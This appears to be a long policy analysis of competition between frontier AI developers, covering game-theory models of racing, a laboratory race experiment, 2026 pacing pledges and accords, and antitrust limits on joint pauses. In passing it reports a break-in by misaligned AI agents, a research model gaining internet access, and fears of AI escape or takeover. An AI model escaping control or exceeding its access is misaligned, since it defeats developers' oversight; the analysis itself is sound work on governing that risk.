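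Once the number of firms passes a certain point, they race to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a successful AGI would earn its builder 10, but building it carries a 20% chance of a disaster that would cost every firm 60. Building it is then worth 8 − 12 = −4 on average. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 12. A firm that joins and has a 50% chance of winning expects to lose only 8, so it joins. It would join even if its entry raised the chance of a disaster to 26%, although all the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI.

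This may explain why the heads of some AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions of dollars on it. Bueno de Mesquita thinks firms may support industry-wide rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety (UChicago Harris, 2026). The fine in the two-company game gave both companies the same motive.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine four kinds of policy, each of which helps in some circumstances:

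- Mergers leave fewer firms in the race.
- Limits on resources such as computing power slow every firm down, but can make AGI more dangerous when it arrives.
- Commitment devices let a firm promise credibly to go more slowly, and its rivals should then slow down too.
- A cautious public project adds a competitor that puts safety before speed, which encourages private firms to be more careful.

The result on computing power matters most for current policy, because many proposals would restrict computing power. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but when there are few firms, they may also improve safety, because each firm can devote some of them to precautions. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Existing developers would welcome such a policy, so the earlier concern about regulatory capture applies fully.

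One of the three had reached a different result a year earlier. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two rivals are the worst case and that further rivals make the race safer. In that model each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger against competitors, but if the loosest developer crosses an unknown threshold, disaster strikes everyone. In Polborn's worked example, the chance of a disaster in the safest equilibrium is

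1 / [1 + (*N*²/(*N* − 1)) × (1 + π/*N*)/(απ)],

where *N* is the number of developers, π is the value of winning compared with the loss from a disaster, and α measures how far a small lead decides who wins. With π at 0.1 and α at 3, the chance is 6.7% with two developers, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. If α is 30, it is 42%, 32% and 21%.

This is because a disaster is just as bad for a developer however many rivals it has, while a small increase in strength is less likely to put it ahead of nine rivals than ahead of one. The result requires π to be no more than 1, which means that no developer would accept an even chance of disaster in return for an even chance of victory. It also requires newcomers to be no more eager to win than the firms already racing, because the most reckless developer determines how much risk they all take. If a third developer joined the first two and valued victory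 twice as much as they did, the chance of a disaster would rise from 6.7% to 11%.

The two results are compatible. In Polborn's earlier model, safety uses up no resources and only the riskiest developer matters, so extra developers add no danger of their own. In the later model, adding developers divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Both models imply that one developer is safer than two, but this is of limited use to a government whose country already has several.

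### Where 18 months and 69 months come from

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between developers racing and slowing down together. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

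Two forces make a developer go faster than developers as a group would want. The first is a commercial prize. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with 33% if all three finish together. The second is an externality, because a catastrophe at any developer destroys all of their businesses but each developer counts only the harm to itself. Delay reduces the danger because safety knowledge has more time to accumulate before models become very capable.

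Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, in which the risk from each month adds up. For *N* racing developers the required reduction is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on speed, and π is now the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, this is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If the three acted as one company, the prize would go to one of them in any case and they would count all of the danger. They would accept the month for a reduction of only 0.25%.

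| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

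In this model, more developers make the race faster, because each takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at any given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each extra developer instead adds its own danger, developers may slow down somewhat as their number grows, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five developers.

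Gan calls the figures illustrative. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based its numbers on judgment. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, and then picks the value of κ that makes this their best choice. The model therefore assumes an 18-month race, rather than predicting one, and calculates how much a common rule would lengthen it.

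The 69 months also depend on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. Over 69 months it would grow almost 3,000-fold, which is why 0.06% of it is enough to complete the research. Investors might not pay for so many chips if the law kept nearly all of them out of research, although developers could still use them to serve customers. Gan leaves the income from those customers out of the companies' calculations. Including it would give developers another reason to limit their research even without a rule. The last row of the table is probably a better guide to what a government might attempt, and its 47% chance of catastrophe is still high.

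One company's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule for everybody. If one of the three developers slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut the share of computing power they use for research only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would bring. If one developer made a smaller cut, reducing research to 10% of its computing power, the risk would fall to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did so.

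Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals would follow a developer that committed to caution. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to one developer's small step toward caution depends on the size of the prize relative to the rest of the business. They slow down a little if the prize is large enough and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's own numbers lie exactly on the boundary, where a small step has no effect on rivals.

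Making developers spend more on safety also helps less than one might expect if they can still choose their speed. When every developer has to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, racing developers feel safer and go faster, raising their research share to 75%, so the risk falls only to 54%. This resembles the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues describe, but it is milder because the rule still reduces the risk.

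One surprising result is that fully open research would slow the race as much as a common rule. If every developer published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, nobody could get ahead, so the prize would no longer reward speed. Each developer's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each would weigh the full danger its work created. Actual practice is far from this. A company that published after three months would have a three-month lead, any research it kept secret would restart the race, and foreign rivals could read whatever it published. Releasing a finished model's weights also reveals much less than publishing every discovery made while developing it.

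The size of all these effects depends on the assumed danger. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, to 4%, instead of by 69 points. Competition for the prize also explains less of the problem when the starting risk is lower. Removing that competition closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the high-risk case. These percentages depend on removing the prize before the externality. Averaged over both orders of removal, they are 44% and 65%.

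If the starting risk is below about 12%, three developers would race faster than the assumed pace even without a prize, so no value of κ leads them to choose it. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figure should be higher, but someone who thinks the danger is low can't conclude much from these numbers.

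### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for a race game, of whom 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary technology company. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

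Unsafe choices put only the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

A player can gain from a single unsafe choice, but both players do badly if they always choose unsafe development. In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins outright and averages 99 points, even in the 90% version. If both always choose unsafe development in that version, they average less than 7 points.

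Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The findings about competition come from analyses the researchers chose afterwards, so a new experiment needs to confirm those findings.

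In the main analysis, the rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose unsafe development. The odds of that choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made an unsafe move. At those odds, a player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time would choose it about 70% of the time. The link was weaker in a second analysis that allowed for differences between groups of players, and it fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

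The evidence on falling behind is thinner than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. When the analysis did not account for first-round choices, the estimate was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. After a round in which the player had chosen unsafe development, the estimates point the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to choose it again. When the analysis combines these situations, the leaders appear slightly more reckless, if anything. The experiment gives stronger support to the claim that recklessness spreads from one rival to another than to the claim that it starts with whoever is losing.

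Every participant had one rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would act with no rivals or with four. Only the unsafe player bore the danger, whereas in Gan's model everyone shares it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players are language models, which followed more extreme strategies than people do.

### What rivalry does for safety

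None of these models lets customers reward the safer company. If there are two developers, a hospital that finds one's AI model unreliable can buy the other's. In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the threat of losing customers to a rival was enough to stop a developer from leaving all the safety work to its customers. A monopolist faces no such threat, because a hospital unhappy with the only good model would have to use it or do without.

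Rivals also make faults easier to find. If one developer's model fails to recognise half of all emergencies and another's fails to recognise a tenth, buyers and regulators learn that the first developer could do better. A court deciding whether a developer took due care can look at what its competitors did. If there is only one developer, its own practice is the only standard available, and most of the people who understand the technology well enough to criticise it may work for that developer.

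Having several suppliers also limits the damage from a single flaw. Suppose each developer's model has a 10% chance of a serious fault in a given year, and faults in different models are unrelated. If every hospital uses the same model, the chance that all of them are affected in the same year is 10%. If two developers each serve half the hospitals, that chance falls to 1%.

The same arithmetic explains why competition looks so dangerous in models of catastrophe. With two developers instead of one, the chance that at least one model has a serious fault rises from 10% to 19%. This increase doesn't matter much if a fault harms only patients at hospitals using that model, because the expected number of patients affected is unchanged. But if a fault could harm everyone, such as by letting a model escape its developer's control, one failure is enough, so the relevant probability is 19%. More competition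 could therefore make medical chatbots safer while making a catastrophe more likely.

Dependence on one supplier is also a political risk. When the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, British companies needed an alternative that the American government did not control, so a second American developer would not have solved their problem. A government would also hesitate to block a dangerous release from the only company whose models its hospitals and security agencies relied on.

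A monopolist would not necessarily stop advancing AI in time to prevent harm. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that even a company without rivals keeps advancing until the extra profit no longer justifies the danger to its own business, without counting the harm to everyone else. Merging all the leading developers would therefore end the race but leave this externality in place. It would also bring the high prices and weak incentives to improve that come with any monopoly.

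### How developers have behaved

The best-known evidence that competition has shortened safety testing is a Financial Times report from April 2025. Testers had six months to examine OpenAI's GPT-4 but only days for the later o3, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One tester called the change reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

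The eight people's accounts are fairly good evidence that testing got shorter, but weaker evidence of why. Between the two models, OpenAI gained stronger rivals, but it also gained experience and may have automated tests that people used to do by hand. Worried testers are also more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a journalist. The insiders' explanation is plausible and fits the theory, but comparing two models from one company can't separate the effect of competition from the effects of everything else that changed.

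More recent decisions point the other way. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. In the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, no company would delay its own work while its rivals carried on.

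The delay can be explained without giving up the theory. A company that is ahead has less to lose by waiting, and a company that expects new laws may want to look responsible. If a serious accident would cost it more than six weeks of sales, waiting could be the more profitable choice. Commenters quoted by InfoQ accused Anthropic and OpenAI of trying to slow down competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the American companies' warnings come as cheaper Chinese open-weight models are eroding their commercial advantage. The timing gives the companies a motive, but it fits a sincere warning equally well, because more dangerous models arrived at the same time as the Chinese competition.

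Release dates are a poor measure of how fast a developer is moving, because a developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Holding a model back from customers therefore need not slow the race, or mean that the developer is resisting the pressure to compete. Using a chart by the independent evaluator METR, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* estimates that Anthropic's best internal model was on average about five points ahead of its best public one on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. Brinton argues that this gap makes the race worse, and proposes limiting developers to publicly released models in their own research.

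To separate the effect of competition from these other causes, researchers would need to see how a developer reacts when competitive pressure changes for an unrelated reason. If a rival's launch slipped because a shipment of chips was late, a developer that was cutting its tests short to keep up should give its testers more time. To check this, researchers would need to know when testing of each model began and ended. Developers seldom publish these dates, but the European Commission could ask for them under its existing power to demand documents.

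## Can companies keep promises to slow down without a law?

If racing makes developers worse off, they could promise one another to be careful. Such a promise has no effect in the two-company game, where the companies meet only once. But real developers release new models every few months, so a company that breaks its promise on one model can expect its rivals to retaliate on the next.

### When is the threat of retaliation enough?

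Suppose companies A and B play the same game every quarter. Each earns 3 if both are careful and 2 if both rush. A company that rushes alone earns 4, while its careful rival earns 1. Each promises to be careful as long as the other is, and to rush forever once it finds out the other has rushed.

Let δ be the weight a company gives to profit one quarter ahead. If δ is 0.8, a profit of 1 next quarter is worth 0.8 today. The weight is low if the company is impatient or thinks the race may soon be over. Let *L* be the number of quarters before the other company discovers any cheating.

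A cheat earns 4 instead of 3 for *L* quarters, then 2 instead of 3 in every later quarter. It therefore gains 1 per quarter at first and loses 1 per quarter afterwards. Weighted by δ, the gains add up to (1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ) and the losses to δᴸ/(1 − δ). The promise holds if the losses are at least as large as the gains, which requires

δᴸ ≥ 1/2.

| Quarters before cheating comes to light | Smallest weight at which the promise holds | Largest chance, each quarter, that the race ends |
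|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 16% |

The last column assumes that the company is otherwise perfectly patient. A company with a weight of 0.8 keeps its promise if its rival would notice cheating within three quarters, since 0.8³ is 0.51, but not if the rival would take four. Faster verification can therefore make a promise credible without any fine.

A promise to slow down can hold even if inspectors sometimes miss cheating. If they have a chance *q* of noticing it in each quarter, the promise holds when δ is at least 1/(1 + *q*). This threshold is 0.5 if inspectors always notice cheating and 0.8 if they notice it one time in four.

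Inspectors also make mistakes, and a false alarm would leave both companies worse off by 1 in every quarter from then on. Quick detection allows a milder response. With a weight of 0.8 and cheating discovered after one quarter, two quarters of rushing are enough to deter it, and the companies can then go back to being careful. If discovery takes three quarters, the rushing has to last at least 14 quarters.

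Promises to slow down are harder to keep if both companies know when the race will end. Neither can retaliate after the last quarter, so both rush in that quarter. Because they expect this, holding back in the quarter before gains them nothing, so they rush then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. A race to AGI may have a final point after which retaliation is impossible, although an uncertain end date undermines promises less than a known one.

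Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation likelier, and four of them correspond to numbers in the game. Changing one payoff by 0.5 at a time shows how much each matters when a rival discovers cheating after one quarter:

- Shared upside means that companies do well when all of them are careful. Raising the 3 to 3.5 cuts the required weight from 0.5 to 0.25.
- Low advantage means that a lone cheat gains little. Lowering the 4 to 3.5 cuts the weight to 0.33.
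- Shared downside means that everyone suffers when all of them rush. Lowering the 2 to 1.5 cuts it to 0.4.
- Low exposure means that a careful company loses little if its rival cheats. Raising the 1 has no effect on the required weight, because a company tempted to cheat doesn't expect to be the victim.

Exposure matters earlier, when a company is deciding whether to go first. Trust, the fifth condition, also matters then, because even a patient company will rush if it expects its rival to.

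### Pacing when a lead lasts

In the repeated game, cheating raises profit for a few quarters but gives no lasting advantage, whereas a developer that secretly races ahead may keep its lead permanently. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of pacing, which means deliberately developing more capable AI more slowly than companies would under competition alone.

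In one model, two companies choose their speed at every moment, from zero up to a maximum. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the maximum speed. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of this threshold, a disaster could end both companies' profits. Each company's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Pacing means staying level with the threshold, and racing means going at full speed.

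If the risk is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

- When λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both companies earn more by racing than by pacing, so no promise to pace forever can hold.
- When λ is between that level and (1 − *g*)α, both earn more if both pace, but a company whose rival always races does best to race too.
- When λ is above (1 − *g*)α, racing is so dangerous that a company would slow down at times even against a rival that never did.

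Suppose a month at full speed raises a company's own profit by about 10% and lowers its rival's by 8%, and safety advances half as fast as capability can. The two boundaries are then risks of 1% and 5% a month, or about 11% and 45% a year. These invented numbers illustrate how much danger it could take to make pacing profitable. Two companies that put the risk at 8% a year would race, though few people would accept that risk. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to others.

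Faster progress in safety makes promises to slow down easier to keep, because companies that match its pace give up less growth. If safety in the example advanced at 90% of the maximum speed instead of 50%, the boundaries would fall to 0.2% and 1% a month.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model. A company that breaks its promise can race in secret until then. With a delay of six months and safety advancing at half speed, it gains a three-month lead and never loses it, because its rival can at most match its speed. In the middle case, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. The table gives the longest delay that allows pacing to last in the same example, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula for companies that discount future profit by 3% a month.

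| Risk of disaster per month when racing | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 1.2% | 2.4 months |
| 1.5% | 6 months |
| 2% | 12 months |
| 3% | 25 months |

Companies that think the danger is moderate need the fastest verification. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay, because rivals would learn about a model before its release. A shorter delay makes pacing possible but not certain, because both companies racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay. Each company still needs some reason to expect the other to hold back.

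This version of the model also assumes that an AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing, shows that unreleased systems can be dangerous. Evaluators inside a company are probably more valuable than the table suggests, since they could also spot dangers that exist before release.

Companies find it harder to agree on pacing when one of them is ahead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader waits while the other company races to catch up, and then both pace. The leader accepts this only if capability is not already too far ahead of safety. If it is, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while the danger from existing models continued. Companies therefore have a reason to agree before the gap between capability and safety grows that large.

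The LessWrong forum post *pause from behind losing heroically* proposes that the weaker company pause first. A developer that will lose the race either way may as well pause, since that lowers the risk of an AI takeover. The leader may then pause too if it is sure to win anyway. This depends on both companies being confident about who will win, which is unlikely when their models are only weeks apart.

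In their earlier paper, which assumes that stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh also found that companies take greater risks when they learn only later that a rival has stopped. Each company holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

### What companies promised in 2026

During 2026 the leading developers moved from promises that each made alone towards statements that many of them signed.

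| Step | What it commits companies to | Who checks | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause promise, dropped in February | Pausing if safeguards were not ready | Mainly Anthropic | Criticism |
| Employees' statement, July | Nothing, since it is a request to the government | Nobody | None |
| Embedded evaluators, 12 September | Giving outsiders the kind of access employees have | The evaluators | Damage to reputation |
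| OpenAI's pauses, summer and September | Nothing lasting | OpenAI | None |
| White House accord, 29 September | Controls, audits and board oversight | Staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Some outside testing and shared alerts | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | No legal penalty |

In the repeated game, Anthropic's old promise gave other companies no reason to be careful in return, because it applied whatever they did. If they had kept rushing, Anthropic would have been left with the payoff of 1. A promise to pause if the others paused too would have been less risky for Anthropic and might have influenced them more.

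In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. Some signatories went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The statement did not bind any company, but it showed managers that many of the people they depended on would support a slowdown.

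After the Hugging Face break-in and the training pause that followed, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might have to pace development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios. OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

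These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a week or two without a law or waiting for its rivals, but they are weak evidence that it would keep a promise to go slowly. OpenAI stopped because its own systems had failed, and carrying on might have led to a worse accident. A pacing agreement would require a company to hold back before anything had gone wrong.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress much faster since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

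1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training methods and safety promises and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In the repeated game, this step reduces *L*, and a smaller *L* would make the promises in the second and third steps possible.

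Altman replied within hours that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators such access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right", as quoted in Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). Of the three replies, only Altman's contained a promise that someone could later check. Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

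Grech writes that President Trump rejected the idea of pacing because he thought it would help China, and on 14 September called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Fifteen days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer NVIDIA.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the two-page accord. First, companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent outsider should check them as well. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly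 to set standards.

The accord creates no new legal duties, though it says turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord could still help with pacing later, because companies that let outsiders examine their controls could more easily prove they were keeping a promise about speed. How much it helps depends on who chooses and pays the auditors. If each company hires its own, the accord repeats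 the arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat.

Rivals also need to know what the auditors find. Three weeks before the accord, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish a different voluntary framework, under which the government reviews frontier models. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objected to keeping that process confidential. A confidential review might catch a dangerous model, but it cannot reassure a competitor that can't see the results.

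The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a strict version would have left several of the most important competitors free to rush.

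### Faster than a law, but easier to abandon

The best argument for voluntary steps is that companies can take them faster than governments can pass and enforce laws. In his June essay, Amodei compared political institutions to a tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello. Anthropic had embedded evaluators working within three months of promising them, while the outside audits that Illinois requires are not due until 2028. If models improve as quickly as Amodei expects, an imperfect check now could be more useful than a better one in two years.

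Amodei also believes good practices spread through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so this is a real incentive, and it would explain why OpenAI might want to match Anthropic's offer. But the evidence comes from Amodei himself, and his company benefits most from the story.

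In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Amodei's argument, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the effect exists but doubts that its benefits outweigh its harms. Recruits may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. More importantly, Amodei says a company has the most influence on its rivals' safety when it is in the lead, and concedes that staying there speeds up the whole field. Anthropic may therefore be encouraging its rivals both to adopt better practices and to go faster.

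Critics reply that companies keep such promises only while it suits them. Events in 2026 partly support this. The promises that survived were mostly about inspection and disclosure, which place little burden on a company. Anthropic's promise to pause was more burdensome, and the company withdrew it before having to keep it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends starting with the less burdensome promises. A developer could record its decisions, name the people who hold each power and state its limits, all without slowing down or revealing what its models can do. Its outlook on slowing down is more pessimistic, because a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer, and investors have already spent money that only pays off if development stays fast.

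Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing. Karpf accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself. Trent calls the idea a "moat", a barrier that protects the leader from its competitors. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would suit the company in front. This motive is a good reason to worry about competition, but it also makes the leader's promise more believable, because a company is more likely to keep a promise that benefits it. Promises from the companies behind are more doubtful, because those companies would have to accept second or third place.

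Amodei argues that companies could coordinate their pacing without sacrificing their commercial advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, however, the leader has to let its rival catch up, which suggests that he may be too optimistic. An agreement that preserved everyone's position would appeal more to Anthropic and less to the others.

Vague wording makes promises easier to abandon. IFP, an American think tank that supports preparing for pacing, notes that the term could cover many policies. Amodei says that pacing means giving companies "adequate time" to make their models safe, with outsiders to confirm it, rather than halting training. One company could take a week and another six months, and both could claim to have taken adequate time. For retaliation to deter cheating, companies need a definition that lets them tell when a rival has cheated, such as a minimum number of weeks between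 training a model and using it for research.

Anthropic's six-week training delay and its 14-day waiting rule, both announced on 30 November, come closer to that. An embedded evaluator could check both. In the earlier example of a model that adds 5% to Anthropic's revenue, a six-week delay would postpone about $375 million in sales, so the delay costs far more than publishing a document. If Anthropic wrote the 14-day rule into its California safety framework, it would become partly a legal promise, but the fine for breaking it would be tiny compared with the sales at stake, and the company could change the framework.

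How much good the delay does depends on the other developers, since in Gan's model one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Similar waiting periods at OpenAI and Google would be better evidence that voluntary pacing can work than any of the year's joint statements. But if those companies use the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic will have a reason to shorten its next delay.

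Verification has worked between rivals who trusted each other far less than AI companies do. *Who Can Say No?* cites the United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But they did so under a treaty between governments, and missiles are easier to count than improvements to an AI model. The companies' agreements also leave out Chinese developers, so American companies that kept their promises would still be competing with developers that hadn't made any.

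Amodei himself does not think promises are enough. His November essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Mowshowitz quotes him as also wanting companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey that law. The Trump administration has so far preferred the opposite approach. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing of the accord, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

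Even developers that trusted one another completely might be legally unable to make the most important promise, which is to pause together. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. According to Lawfare, a joint pause would be automatically illegal under antitrust law if an American court treated it as an agreement to restrict output.

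## May competing AI companies lawfully agree to slow down?

Since 1890, section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, has forbidden every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts read this as a ban on agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. A company that slows down by itself does not violate section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow, because it has made no agreement with them.

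The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and injured customers can bring antitrust cases. Customers who win receive three times their loss, and any one company in the agreement may have to pay the whole amount.

### Two ways of judging an agreement

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or making products worse. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, perhaps by creating a product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

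A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without hearing any justification. The plaintiff only has to prove that the companies made the agreement. Price-fixing is the best-known example, and agreements to limit output are also illegal per se because they have the same effect. Suppose two companies each make 100 machines for $8 apiece and sell them for $10. If they agree to make only 80 each and the price rises to $12, each company's profit goes up from $200 to $320, while customers pay more and get fewer machines.

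Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could hold it illegal per se.

The American government has also challenged agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing devices to reduce pollution. The companies settled, so no court decided whether such an agreement was illegal per se. The case differs from an AI pause because the carmakers allegedly slowed work that would have made their products less harmful.

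### Football and bridges

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), two universities challenged the body that runs American college sport for limiting how many football games its members could show on television. The Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se. But it applied the more lenient rule of reason, because teams must agree on some things, such as the rules of the game, to have anything to sell. The Court still found the limits unlawful.

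AI developers would find it hard to use the same exception, because each can build and sell a model alone, whereas a football league cannot exist unless its teams cooperate. Developers could argue that customers will not trust any frontier model until the whole industry has shown that it is safe, but so many customers already pay for these models that this seems unlikely.

The more serious obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true and called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the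 public, so courts could not exempt an industry that thought competition too dangerous.

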